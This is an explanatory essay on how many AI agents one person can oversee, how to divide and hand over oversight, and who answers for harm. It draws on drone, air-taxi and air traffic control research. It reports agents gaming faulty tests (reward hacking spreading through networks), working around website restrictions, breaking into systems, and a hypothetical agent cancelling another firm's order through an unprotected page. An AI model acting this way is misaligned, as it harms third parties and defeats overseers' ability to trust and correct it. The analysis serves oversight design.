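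After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A developer can take a test offline, though this makes it somewhat less realistic. The furniture maker can't do the same with its purchasing agent, because the agent has to enter the supplier's platform to buy anything.

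## How many AI agents can one overseer watch, and how should they be shared out?

A person can probably supervise from two or three AI agents to several dozen, depending mostly on how long each agent can safely go without attention. Robotics researchers have studied the same question about robots for more than 20 years. They call the number of robots that one operator can handle at once "fan-out".

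### The fan-out formula

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. It is usually written as:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. Suppose a coding agent works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it works, its operator can help nine other agents for a minute each, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one operator can handle, is ten.

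The results depend heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study of simulated search robots, in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed single robots that needed only 21 to 45 seconds of help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. It estimates that ten such robots would take up 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of one operator's time, depending on the task. By the formula, one person could run more than 30 of them even on the most demanding task.

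But several robots may need help at once. If each of ten robots needs the operator 3.08 per cent of the time, at random moments, the chance that the operator is already busy with one of the other nine when a robot needs help is 1 − 0.9692⁹, or about 25 per cent. So roughly one call in four would have to wait, although the operator would be idle more than two-thirds of the time.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

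fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the coding agent typically waits two minutes before its operator attends to it, the fan-out drops from ten to 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. The agent waits partly because the operator is busy with another agent and partly because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones each. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they had to queue, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Counting these delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent. More automation helped, though operators still overlooked drones that needed them. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

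One of the aids, which highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, seems to have made things worse. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) gives another reason why the usual formulas overestimate fan-out. They use one term, neglect time, for both how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator thinks it can. The actual time sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the more the operator misjudges that time, the further fan-out falls below the limit. Operators waste time if they check a reliable agent every two minutes, and they find damage late if they leave an unreliable one alone for an hour. New versions of AI models arrive every few months, so an overseer's estimate can go out of date even if the task stays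 the same.

### One pilot, twelve aircraft

NASA has studied remote pilots who each manage several uncrewed aircraft. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, used recordings from an experiment in which 12 pilots managed either four or 12 simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay. The pilots had to radio air traffic controllers for permission to take off, cross controlled airspace and land, and each exchange took about 14 seconds. Saephan and Sadler then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft from four to 12.

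| Aircraft | Pilot's time spent on calls | Average wait before a call starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Tripling the number of aircraft makes the wait almost ten times as long. In the standard queueing formula that the study uses, the average wait is the length of a call multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the pilot is busy. For a 14-second call, the average wait is 14 × 0.8/0.2 = 56 seconds when the pilot is busy 80 per cent of the time, and more than two minutes at 90 per cent. An overseer who is free a fifth of the time may therefore be too slow for an agent that needs an answer within 30 seconds.

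Saephan and Sadler cite earlier findings that operators perform worse when they are busy less than 40 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the time, which would suggest giving each pilot six to ten aircraft. That estimate is optimistic, because the simulation includes only radio calls and lets the pilot switch between aircraft instantly. In the original experiment, pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload near the top of the scale, and mistakes such as using the wrong call sign were common even with four.

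### What an approval rate can hide

There are few direct measurements of how many AI agents a person can supervise. Companies can easily count how often people approve an agent's requests, but this figure is hard to interpret. Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of the requests they see. They may be right to, if 93 per cent are harmless, or they may have stopped reading them. To find out, a company would have to include harmful requests in a test and count how many its staff refuse.

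Careless approval also inflates fan-out. If each agent asks for permission every two minutes and reading a request properly takes 30 seconds, one person can handle 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 agents. If that person starts clicking "approve" after three seconds, the formula gives 41. Oversight would look eight times more efficient, even though the person was barely reading the requests. A fan-out figure for AI agents means little without the share of errors that the overseer missed.

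Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that approving single actions can't work for agents. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, the agent saves her little work, but if she only reviews overall patterns, she may not discover a breach of confidentiality until after it has happened. They propose that, before the agent starts, she set out rules, values and the conditions under which it should call her, then inspect the results and refine the rules.

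This would lengthen neglect time, which is the most effective way to raise fan-out. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and don't test how well people write such rules. The drone experiment suggests one difficulty, since operators who only had to step in for exceptions still failed to notice some of them. So the agent's software should detect when a condition for calling the overseer has been met, rather than leaving her to notice it.

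### The limits of AI monitors

A company can run as many copies of a monitor as it is willing to pay for, so a monitor has no fan-out in the usual sense. Its cost depends on how much it reads. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step. A monitor that reads each step once reads 100,000 tokens. If the monitor instead rereads the whole record at every step to judge each action in context, it reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about five million tokens. Storing text that the model has already processed makes rereading cheaper, but the number of tokens reread still grows with the square of the number of steps.

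Some records are also too long to read in one go. OpenAI's mathematics run used around 10,000 agents, which produced 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. A monitor that could read a million tokens at a time would have to split an average record into 13 pieces or work from summaries. It could then miss a plan whose first and last steps were in different pieces.

False alarms again limit how many agents one person can oversee, because somebody has to deal with them. Claude Code's monitor blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions with its first stage alone and 0.4 per cent with both stages. Suppose each agent proposes 30 actions an hour and a person spends two minutes on each one that the monitor blocks. Thirty blocked actions would fill the hour, so each agent takes up a share of the person's time equal to the false-alarm rate.

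Assume that the person, like an en route controller, should be busy no more than 80 per cent of the time and spends 10 per cent on background work. That leaves 70 per cent for false alarms:

- First stage alone: 0.70 ÷ 0.085 = 8 agents
- Both stages: 0.70 ÷ 0.004 = 175 agents

The second stage lets one person cover about 20 times as many agents, but it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through without the person seeing them. When a company advertises one supervisor for 175 agents, that ratio mainly reflects how rarely its monitor raises an alarm.

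### AI agents on the controllers' course

Researchers have tried to automate air traffic control for more than 50 years, and a recent test shows how far software is from doing the overseer's whole job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how two AI agents took simulator exams from the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain. One agent, Hawk, followed rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, searched for efficient flight paths. Neither was a language model. Each controlled traffic for three half-hour sessions while instructors graded it.

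| Agent and date of exam | Skills good enough to pass | Skills not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning and controlling | Safety |

Neither agent passed, because a candidate must be satisfactory in every skill. Yet the assessors reported no loss of separation by either agent. The course requires controllers to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. Hawk's assessor found six failures to do this, although the aircraft stayed apart.

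This standard is useful for anyone who supervises several agents, because it makes them safe to leave unattended. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent is told "Collect quotes, but don't order", it can do no harm while its overseer is held up elsewhere, but "Order at noon unless I tell you not to" would let it place a bad order. Both instructions might lead to the same purchase on a normal day, and a company that looked only at results would rate them equally.

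The exam provides little evidence about handoffs. Carvell and colleagues left out radio skills and radar handovers, and fixed in advance the height at which each aircraft had to leave the sector. Hawk earned its satisfactory grade for coordination by meeting those exit heights, without having to negotiate any with a neighbouring controller.

### How fast can agents cross a boundary?

Handing agents over also takes time, which can be estimated with the workload model for en route sectors. Suppose an overseer needs 15 seconds to receive an agent, close to the 14-second calls in the NASA experiment, and each agent stays for 60 seconds. Handoffs then take 15/60, or a quarter, of the overseer's time for each agent present. If background work takes 10 per cent of the overseer's time and total workload is limited to 80 per cent, 70 per cent is left for handoffs, so the overseer can handle at most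 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8 agents at a time.

But an overseer who only receives agents isn't much use, so the third column in the table adds a ten-second check on each agent every five minutes. The last column also allows two minutes for each handoff, because an overseer can read only about 60 words in 15 seconds.

| Agent's stay | Agents, 15-second handoffs only | Agents, with checks | Agents, with checks and two-minute handoffs |
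|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 14 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 minutes | 56 | 15.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 hour | 168 | 18.7 | 10.5 |

These figures are upper limits because they leave out serious problems and conflicts between agents. If each agent stays with an overseer for an hour, checking takes most of the overseer's time, and quick handoffs hardly matter. If each agent stays for a minute but takes two minutes to understand, one agent would need nearly three overseers.

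Human handoffs therefore suit only agents that change overseers infrequently, such as one that moves from a week of design work to a week of purchasing. When an agent calls six tools in a minute, software needs to accept or refuse it at each one, under rules that people have agreed beforehand. If the software raises an alarm, a person can still take over the agent in trouble without having to take over every agent.

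### Three ways to share out the agents

The number of crossings depends on how an organisation divides its oversight. The main choices are to give each overseer a territory (a tool, a computer system or an organisation), a set of agents, or a type of action. At the furniture maker, they might work like this:

| Partition | Example | What the overseer knows best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
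| By territory | One person watches every agent in the ordering system | How that system works and what usually goes wrong | A handoff whenever an agent moves to another system |
| By agent | One person follows the purchasing agent until the hinges arrive | What the agent is supposed to achieve | Conflicts between agents often involve two overseers |
| By type of action | One person checks every payment | What a suspicious payment looks like | Nobody may see the whole task |

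The company can't freely choose how to divide oversight at its own boundary. Its purchasing agent may have one overseer from start to finish inside the company, but the supplier will still control the ordering platform. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Dividing oversight by agent reduces the handoffs within a company but not those between companies.

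An overseer can be assigned to a territory or to particular agents, and remote pilots face this choice directly. In the NASA study *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff discussed it with 13 pilots, controllers and a dispatcher. One pilot could keep an uncrewed cargo aircraft for its whole flight, as airline crews do, but might then have to follow weather and traffic in several distant places, and would need flights that all fitted into one shift. The study therefore assumed separate pilots for the ground, the area around the airport and the cruise. Each would know the local conditions well, but aircraft would regularly be handed from one pilot to another in mid-flight.

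The group also discussed which aircraft an overloaded pilot should hand over. Most would keep the aircraft with a problem and hand over the ones flying normally, because a colleague can understand a normal flight faster. They made an exception for a normal aircraft in busy airspace, which might be harder to hand over than a troubled one in a quiet cruise. These are expert opinions and not test results, but the same reasoning applies to AI agents. An overseer investigating a strange payment has probably spent 20 minutes learning the background. Handing over five agents doing routine work would be quicker than explaining that background to a colleague.

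Dividing oversight by type of action avoids handing over whole agents, and specialists may judge their own type of action better. But they can miss harm that builds up from actions that look innocent separately. In the earlier example of the stolen table, the overseer of refunds would have seen a reasonable £30 refund, and the overseer of addresses would have seen an ordinary change of address. A study of 28 people working with eight robots, *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), concluded that specialisation might not be the best way to divide responsibility, because some overlap gave operators flexibility and increased their trust in each other. That trust isn't always an advantage, since each overseer may rely on the other to be watching.

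### When one controller keeps the flight

Air traffic researchers have tested dividing the work by agent, which they call "flight-centric" control. Several controllers share one large area, and each is responsible for particular aircraft from entry to exit. *25 years of Flight Centric ATC research* (Finck, Weber and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to 2001. In a simulation run in late 2010 by DLR, Germany's aerospace centre, eight working controllers managed up to six aircraft each across the country's entire upper airspace (DLR, 2011).

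Later trials took place under SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management. *Feasibility and Benefits of Implementing Flight Centric ATC* (Gil, Vidaller and colleagues, 2023) reports one from October 2022 with 12 Spanish controllers, covering airspace above 36,500 feet in the southern part of the Madrid centre's area. The trial introduced a new role, the allocator, which a supervisor or an existing controller could take on. The allocator assigned each flight to a team between 20 and five minutes before it arrived, normally by the direction it was heading.

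Calculations using traffic from July and August 2019 showed that flight-centric control would have needed fewer controller hours on every day. In the simulation, however, many conflicts involved aircraft that belonged to different teams and were on different radio frequencies, so resolving them took more coordination and more time. The controllers didn't consider the method of assigning flights entirely safe, and they wanted clearer rules about who had to resolve a conflict. They were new to both the airspace and the equipment, which probably made the arrangement look worse.

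If m controllers each have an equal share of the flights, assigned at random, the chance that the same controller has both aircraft in a conflict is 1/m. The chance that two controllers share the conflict is therefore 1 − 1/m, which is 50 per cent for two controllers, 75 per cent for four and 83 per cent for six.

Assigning flights to teams by direction may be worse than assigning them at random. Aircraft whose paths cross are flying in different directions, so they are likely to belong to different teams. The Spanish controllers suggested assigning flights by their expected conflicts instead. That would keep more conflicts within one team, provided the allocator could predict them.

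Whether flight-centric control saves work depends on how long shared conflicts take. The earlier example of a sector 183 nautical miles long can give an idea. Cutting it into four across the flow of traffic gave four teams a total capacity of 27.7 aircraft. Now suppose the same four teams share the whole area and each keeps its flights for the full 20 minutes. With the same task times from Welch and colleagues, and n aircraft per team, capacity is the value of 4n at which:

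0.1 + 15n/1,200 + 2n/300 + k × 14.08 × (16n² + 4n)/40,000 = 0.8

Here k is the average work per conflict, relative to a conflict that one team resolves alone in 50 seconds. Three-quarters of the conflicts involve two teams.

| Arrangement of the four teams | k | Aircraft in all |
|---|---|---|
| Four sectors in a row | – | 27.7 |
| Flight-centric, sharing a conflict adds no work | 1 | 37.9 |
| Flight-centric, each of the two teams spends 50 seconds | 1.75 | 29.6 |
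| Flight-centric, each of the two teams spends 70 seconds | 2.35 | 25.9 |

The advantage disappears when a shared conflict takes each team about a minute. The comparison is a little unfair to flight-centric control, because it ignores the coordination that sector teams need for conflicts near their boundaries. Even so, which arrangement is better depends on a few extra seconds of talking per conflict, so clear rules about which aircraft gives way may matter more than how the traffic is divided. Korn, Edinger and colleagues had already identified controller coordination as critical, and found that the right-of-way rules pilots use when flying by sight seemed insufficient. According to CORDIS's *Flight Centric ATC Project*, the main research needs of the current European project still include ways to allocate flights and manage conflicts.

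### One agent in trouble, or all of them

A second SESAR trial simulated what happens when something goes wrong. *Performance Review of Non-Nominal Scenarios in a Validation Exercise*, by Capiot, Martins and Weber, describes how ten controllers shared the upper airspace over Hungary. When an aircraft lost cabin pressure and had to dive, its label showed the emergency on every controller's screen, and the others immediately moved their own aircraft out of the way. That aircraft's controller could concentrate on the emergency, whereas a sector controller would also have had to clear the surrounding traffic.

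A thunderstorm was harder to manage. Many aircraft had to turn at once, and each controller knew the plans only for their own aircraft. Five conflicts came within two minutes of a loss of separation, and the tool meant to warn of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead had predicted none of them. Some controllers created conflicts on purpose because they expected the other aircraft to turn away from the storm anyway. One said, "I knew it would work and I was right". Three of the ten controllers rated their awareness of the traffic as poor. The trial didn't compare these results with ordinary sectors, where storms also cause trouble, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the partition.

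The same contrast should apply to AI agents. If one purchasing agent runs into trouble, an overseer who has followed it from the start is well placed to help. If the main supplier's platform goes down, ten overseers may each sensibly send their agent to the same second supplier, and together buy up its stock or exceed the company's credit. An overseer responsible for dealings with that supplier would see all ten orders. A company that assigns overseers by agent still needs someone to watch what the agents share, such as a budget, a database or a supplier.

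### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Agents that share their work can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test cases. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed, or stop and report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

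Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three further rounds. Cheating occurred among 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent of the rest.

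An overseer who looked at each agent separately would have found many cheats but no reason for them. Judging individual cases well wasn't enough to stop cheating from spreading either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them, about a third, went on to cheat.

How overseers divide such a network determines how much of the spread each can see. In half of the design, the agents sat on a 16-by-16 grid that wrapped around at the edges, with 768 links between neighbours. If four overseers each take an 8-by-8 block of the 256 agents, 124 of the links, or 16 per cent, run between two overseers. If the company assigns agents at random, about 75 per cent of the links do, by the same rule of 1 − 1/m as for conflicts between aircraft. The overseer who catches the planted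 cheater would then oversee, on average, only one or two of the cheater's six neighbours.

A block is possible only if the links are clustered. Vaid also built networks with reshuffled links, so that an agent's neighbours were seldom linked to each other. Dividing such a network into four would cut many more links. Cheating spread to slightly more agents in these networks (34 per cent compared with 26), but the experiment was too small to establish that the difference was real.

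On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread wasn't inevitable. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so we can't apply the percentages to purchasing or customer service.

Warnings helped if they came early. When the honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without the messages. In smaller teams that were warned, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the record showed it as accepted. An overseer therefore has to warn the whole group before an automatic check approves the first cheat.

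This favours giving one overseer the shared record and all the agents that write to it, even if they work on different tasks. A group of 256 is too large for one person, so several overseers would have to divide it where the agents are least connected. Each overseer would then need the authority to warn the others' agents, or to remove a bad example from the record, without waiting for a colleague to notice the same problem.

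## Who answers for harm at a boundary?

When an agent or an aircraft causes harm, one party may have had the duty to prevent it, another may be to blame and a third may have to pay. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers, a German court held Germany liable to the Russian airline, and the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide paid victims' families.

Writers on AI often say there is a "responsibility gap" when any of the three questions has no answer. In the hinge order, neither company had agreed to check the quantity, so nobody clearly had the duty. It would be hard to blame the employee, who saw only a report that looked correct. But the furniture maker would probably still owe the supplier for 4,000 boxes, unless the platform's terms allowed returns.

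### Machines that nobody could predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. He reasoned that it seems unjust to hold people responsible unless they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. An ordinary machine's manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by setting out what the machine will do. Similarly, the user is responsible if a candle burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

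A machine that learns as it works upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the system would learn, and nobody gave it a wrong command. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seems unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

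Most current AI agents don't retrain themselves as they work, but their developers still can't predict individual actions. Matthias also noted that software agents act outside their creator's "observation horizon", and that the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had given a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

But being unable to predict a particular act doesn't remove all responsibility for it. Matthias accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for an earlier choice, such as selling such lifts without proper warnings. Matthias also mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although people can owe money without having done anything wrong. Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) cites strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it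 couldn't have controlled the outcome.

### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

- **Culpability:** people contribute to a harm, but each has a good excuse because nobody could reasonably have foreseen or avoided it.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their decisions to each other, like a doctor who can't tell a patient how an AI system reached a diagnosis.
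- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software behind it.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use AI don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Culpability concerns who is to blame, active responsibility concerns who has a duty to act, and the two kinds of accountability concern who must explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't treat payment as a separate gap, but they warn that victims are less likely to receive compensation when everyone has an excuse. They also warn against relying on new liability rules alone, since a company could pay for every accident without anyone in it learning to prevent the next one.

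Some of these gaps are older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extends this to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters involving large organisations. Blaming individuals can punish people who couldn't have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats its careless and careful members alike.

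Thompson thinks individual responsibility can go further than people usually suppose, because many common excuses are bad. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excused one person, it would excuse each of the others, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive needn't have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake to be responsible for it, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable.

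This is a good reply to Matthias. A company that runs an agent on live websites can't know which page the agent will misuse. But Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had worked around restrictions on real sites, so a company can now hardly claim that the general risk is unforeseeable.

Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm may be greater than all the individual faults put together. Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must watch for defects in the organisation's structure and either correct them or recommend changes. If they fail, "we will know whom to blame". These people need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friendly colleagues. Thompson also acknowledges the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands.

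Johnson likewise argues that whether a gap appears "depends on human choices not technological complexity". Society can choose to use a machine that nobody fully controls and still require someone to answer for it. Johnson sees good reason to require this, since holding people responsible keeps pressure on developers to make their products safe.

This seems right, but naming a responsible person doesn't establish what that person should have done. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and they think society can accept this if the risk is as low as is feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object, on similar grounds, that engineers mostly agree on what reasonable care is for a bridge, while the standard for AI is still in dispute.

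Thompson's remedy also needs someone with the authority to make the appointment. The furniture maker can put a manager in charge of its agents, and the supplier can do the same for its platform, but neither can appoint anyone to answer for what happens between them. Reid and colleagues recognise that no existing actor is responsible for some risks.

Sometimes a responsible party exists but nobody can identify it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The first term fits the week after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI was responsible for the agents but neither company knew it. The second fits the furniture maker's employee, who answers for an order she can't cancel.

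### What the courts did after Zagreb and Überlingen

Air traffic control assigns its duties unusually clearly, so its accidents offer a test of how far that settles blame and payment.

After the Zagreb collision, prosecutors charged the controllers under a law against endangering traffic, and the trial opened in April 1977. The court convicted only the upper-sector controller and sentenced him to seven years in prison. Other controllers petitioned on his behalf, and the authorities released him in November 1978, after a little over two years in custody.

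The Zagreb controller was responsible for the airspace where the aircraft collided, but he was working alone and had less than a minute to act after the DC-9's crew called. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that when nobody is clearly to blame, people may look for a scapegoat. The Zagreb case suggests that scapegoating can also happen when the duty is clear on paper, because the last person to hold it is easy to identify.

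After Überlingen, Swiss prosecutors looked further up the organisation and in August 2006 charged eight Skyguide employees with manslaughter. In September 2007 the court convicted four managers and acquitted the other four employees. It gave three of the managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth. The controller who had been on duty had already died in February 2004, when a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him at his home.

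The Swiss verdict is closer to Thompson's approach. Skyguide's managers could have ended the practice of leaving one controller alone at night, whereas the controller could only do his best with the two workstations in front of him.

Skyguide paid some families long before the verdict. Expatica (2003) reports that families of the Russian aircrew accepted between $100,000 and $300,000 each from the company in November 2003, depending on income and number of dependants. Skyguide also made payments of about 30,000 to 36,000 Swiss francs to the families of the children who died. Some relatives sought more, but Switzerland's Federal Court rejected their appeals in 2011.

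Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany because the aircraft had collided in German airspace that Swiss controllers managed. On 27 July 2006 a court in Konstanz ruled in the airline's favour. According to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006), the court found that Germany had breached its constitution and that the task of securing the airspace had "never been effectively transferred" to Switzerland. Business Recorder quotes the court as saying that Germany therefore couldn't pass the liability on to Skyguide.

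The air traffic standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, allow this kind of delegation. Under these standards, in Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention, each state must arrange air traffic services over its own territory but may delegate the job to another state if both agree. Under a note to the rule, the delegating state keeps its sovereignty, and the other state is responsible only for technical and operational matters. The rule doesn't specify who compensates victims, so the two states have to settle that themselves or leave it to the courts.

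The difficulty in Konstanz was German law, which then reserved air traffic administration for federal authorities. Germany amended its constitution in 2009 to let foreign organisations do the work if they are authorised under European law.

The Konstanz judgment is weak authority for other cases because the German government appealed and then, in late 2013, reached an agreement with the airline before a higher court had decided the legal questions. It had been clear for years which controllers managed that airspace, but more than 11 years after the collision, no court had made a final ruling on whether Germany had to pay for their mistakes.

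### Duties under current AI law

The European Union's AI Act divides duties mainly between providers, which develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems, but most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" ones. These include certain safety components and systems intended for areas such as education or the administration of justice, but would not normally include an agent that buys hinges.

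The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Once they apply, a deployer will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, the deployer will have to inform the provider first and then the authorities.

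The provider then has to report the incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

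Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly. Its drafters wrote it before agents were in wide use, and it depends on clear roles for each company. With agents, the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the company that uses it each know different things about what the agent does. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that requiring providers to disclose more will solve this many-hands problem.

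California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law defines such incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The false tip in Philadelphia clearly falls outside this definition.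 The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would count only if it met one of the conditions about catastrophic risk.

Under both laws, incident reports go to public authorities. Neither law requires a developer or deployer to tell the outside organisation whose systems its agent entered, and California exempts the reports from public-records requests.

Data-protection law requires some companies to tell people about a breach, but the duty usually falls first on the company that was breached. In the EU, a company that controls personal data must generally report a breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours, and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. So if an agent breaks into a company, the company may have to warn its customers, but these rules don't require the agent's owner to warn the company.

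Contracts and ordinary negligence law may fill part of the gap. A company whose agent has created a continuing danger might have to take reasonable steps to prevent further harm, which could include a warning. But a court would normally decide this after the harm had occurred, and only if the victim had found out whom to sue.

### A cancelled order

An example shows how these duties fit together. Suppose the furniture maker, its hinge supplier and a small joinery are all in the EU, and a Californian company developed the model behind the purchasing agent. The supplier has run out of hinges. The agent finds an administration page that the supplier left unprotected, cancels the joinery's order for 3,000 hinges and buys them for the furniture maker. The joinery has to stop work for a week and loses €20,000.

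| Who might owe something | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Joinery | The hinges or compensation, depending on their contract |
| Furniture maker | Supplier | Compensation, if the agent broke the platform's terms |
| Model developer | Furniture maker | Whatever their contract promises, which may be little |
| Supplier | Data-protection authority | A report, if the page exposed personal data and this puts people at risk |
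| Furniture maker | Joinery | Perhaps compensation for negligence, but the claim is uncertain |
| Furniture maker or model developer | Public authorities | No report under the AI Act or SB 53 |
| Furniture maker or model developer | Supplier or joinery | No warning under the AI Act or SB 53 |

The joinery's best claim is probably against the supplier, which promised to deliver the hinges. A direct claim against the furniture maker is harder because the two have no contract, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, wouldn't help the joinery, because only individuals can claim under them.

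The supplier could then try to recover its costs from the furniture maker, but only if it knew what had happened. Its own records might show only that somebody had cancelled one order and that another customer had bought the stock soon afterwards. The furniture maker's log shows that its agent did both. If the furniture maker has no duty to disclose this and keeps quiet, the supplier may blame a software fault and never make a claim, even if the furniture maker has a duty to pay.

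The employee who asked the agent to buy hinges could hardly have expected it to cancel somebody else's order. By Thompson's test, a manager who let the agent use the web without limits or monitoring has a weaker excuse, because agents were already known to work around obstacles. The supplier's managers also bear some of the blame because they left the page unprotected.

More serious harm would create duties to report it, but still not to the victim. Suppose the agent had been buying medicines and cancelled a hospital's order, and a patient died as a result. The model's developer would probably have to report this to the EU's AI Office, if the model was powerful enough for that duty to apply. It might also have to report to California, if the events counted as a loss of control. The hospital could spend weeks looking for a fault in its own ordering system while two governments had reports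 that named the agent.

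## What would a handoff between overseers of AI agents have to contain?

A handoff between overseers of AI agents would need seven elements, each to guard against a failure that has occurred in air traffic control.

| Element | Aviation failure that shows the need |
|---|---|
| A verifiable identity | Near Varna in 2015, the Sofia controller could see an airliner on radar but couldn't identify it |
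| The agent's task and current state | Over Brazil in 2006, controllers passed on a planned altitude as if it were the real one |
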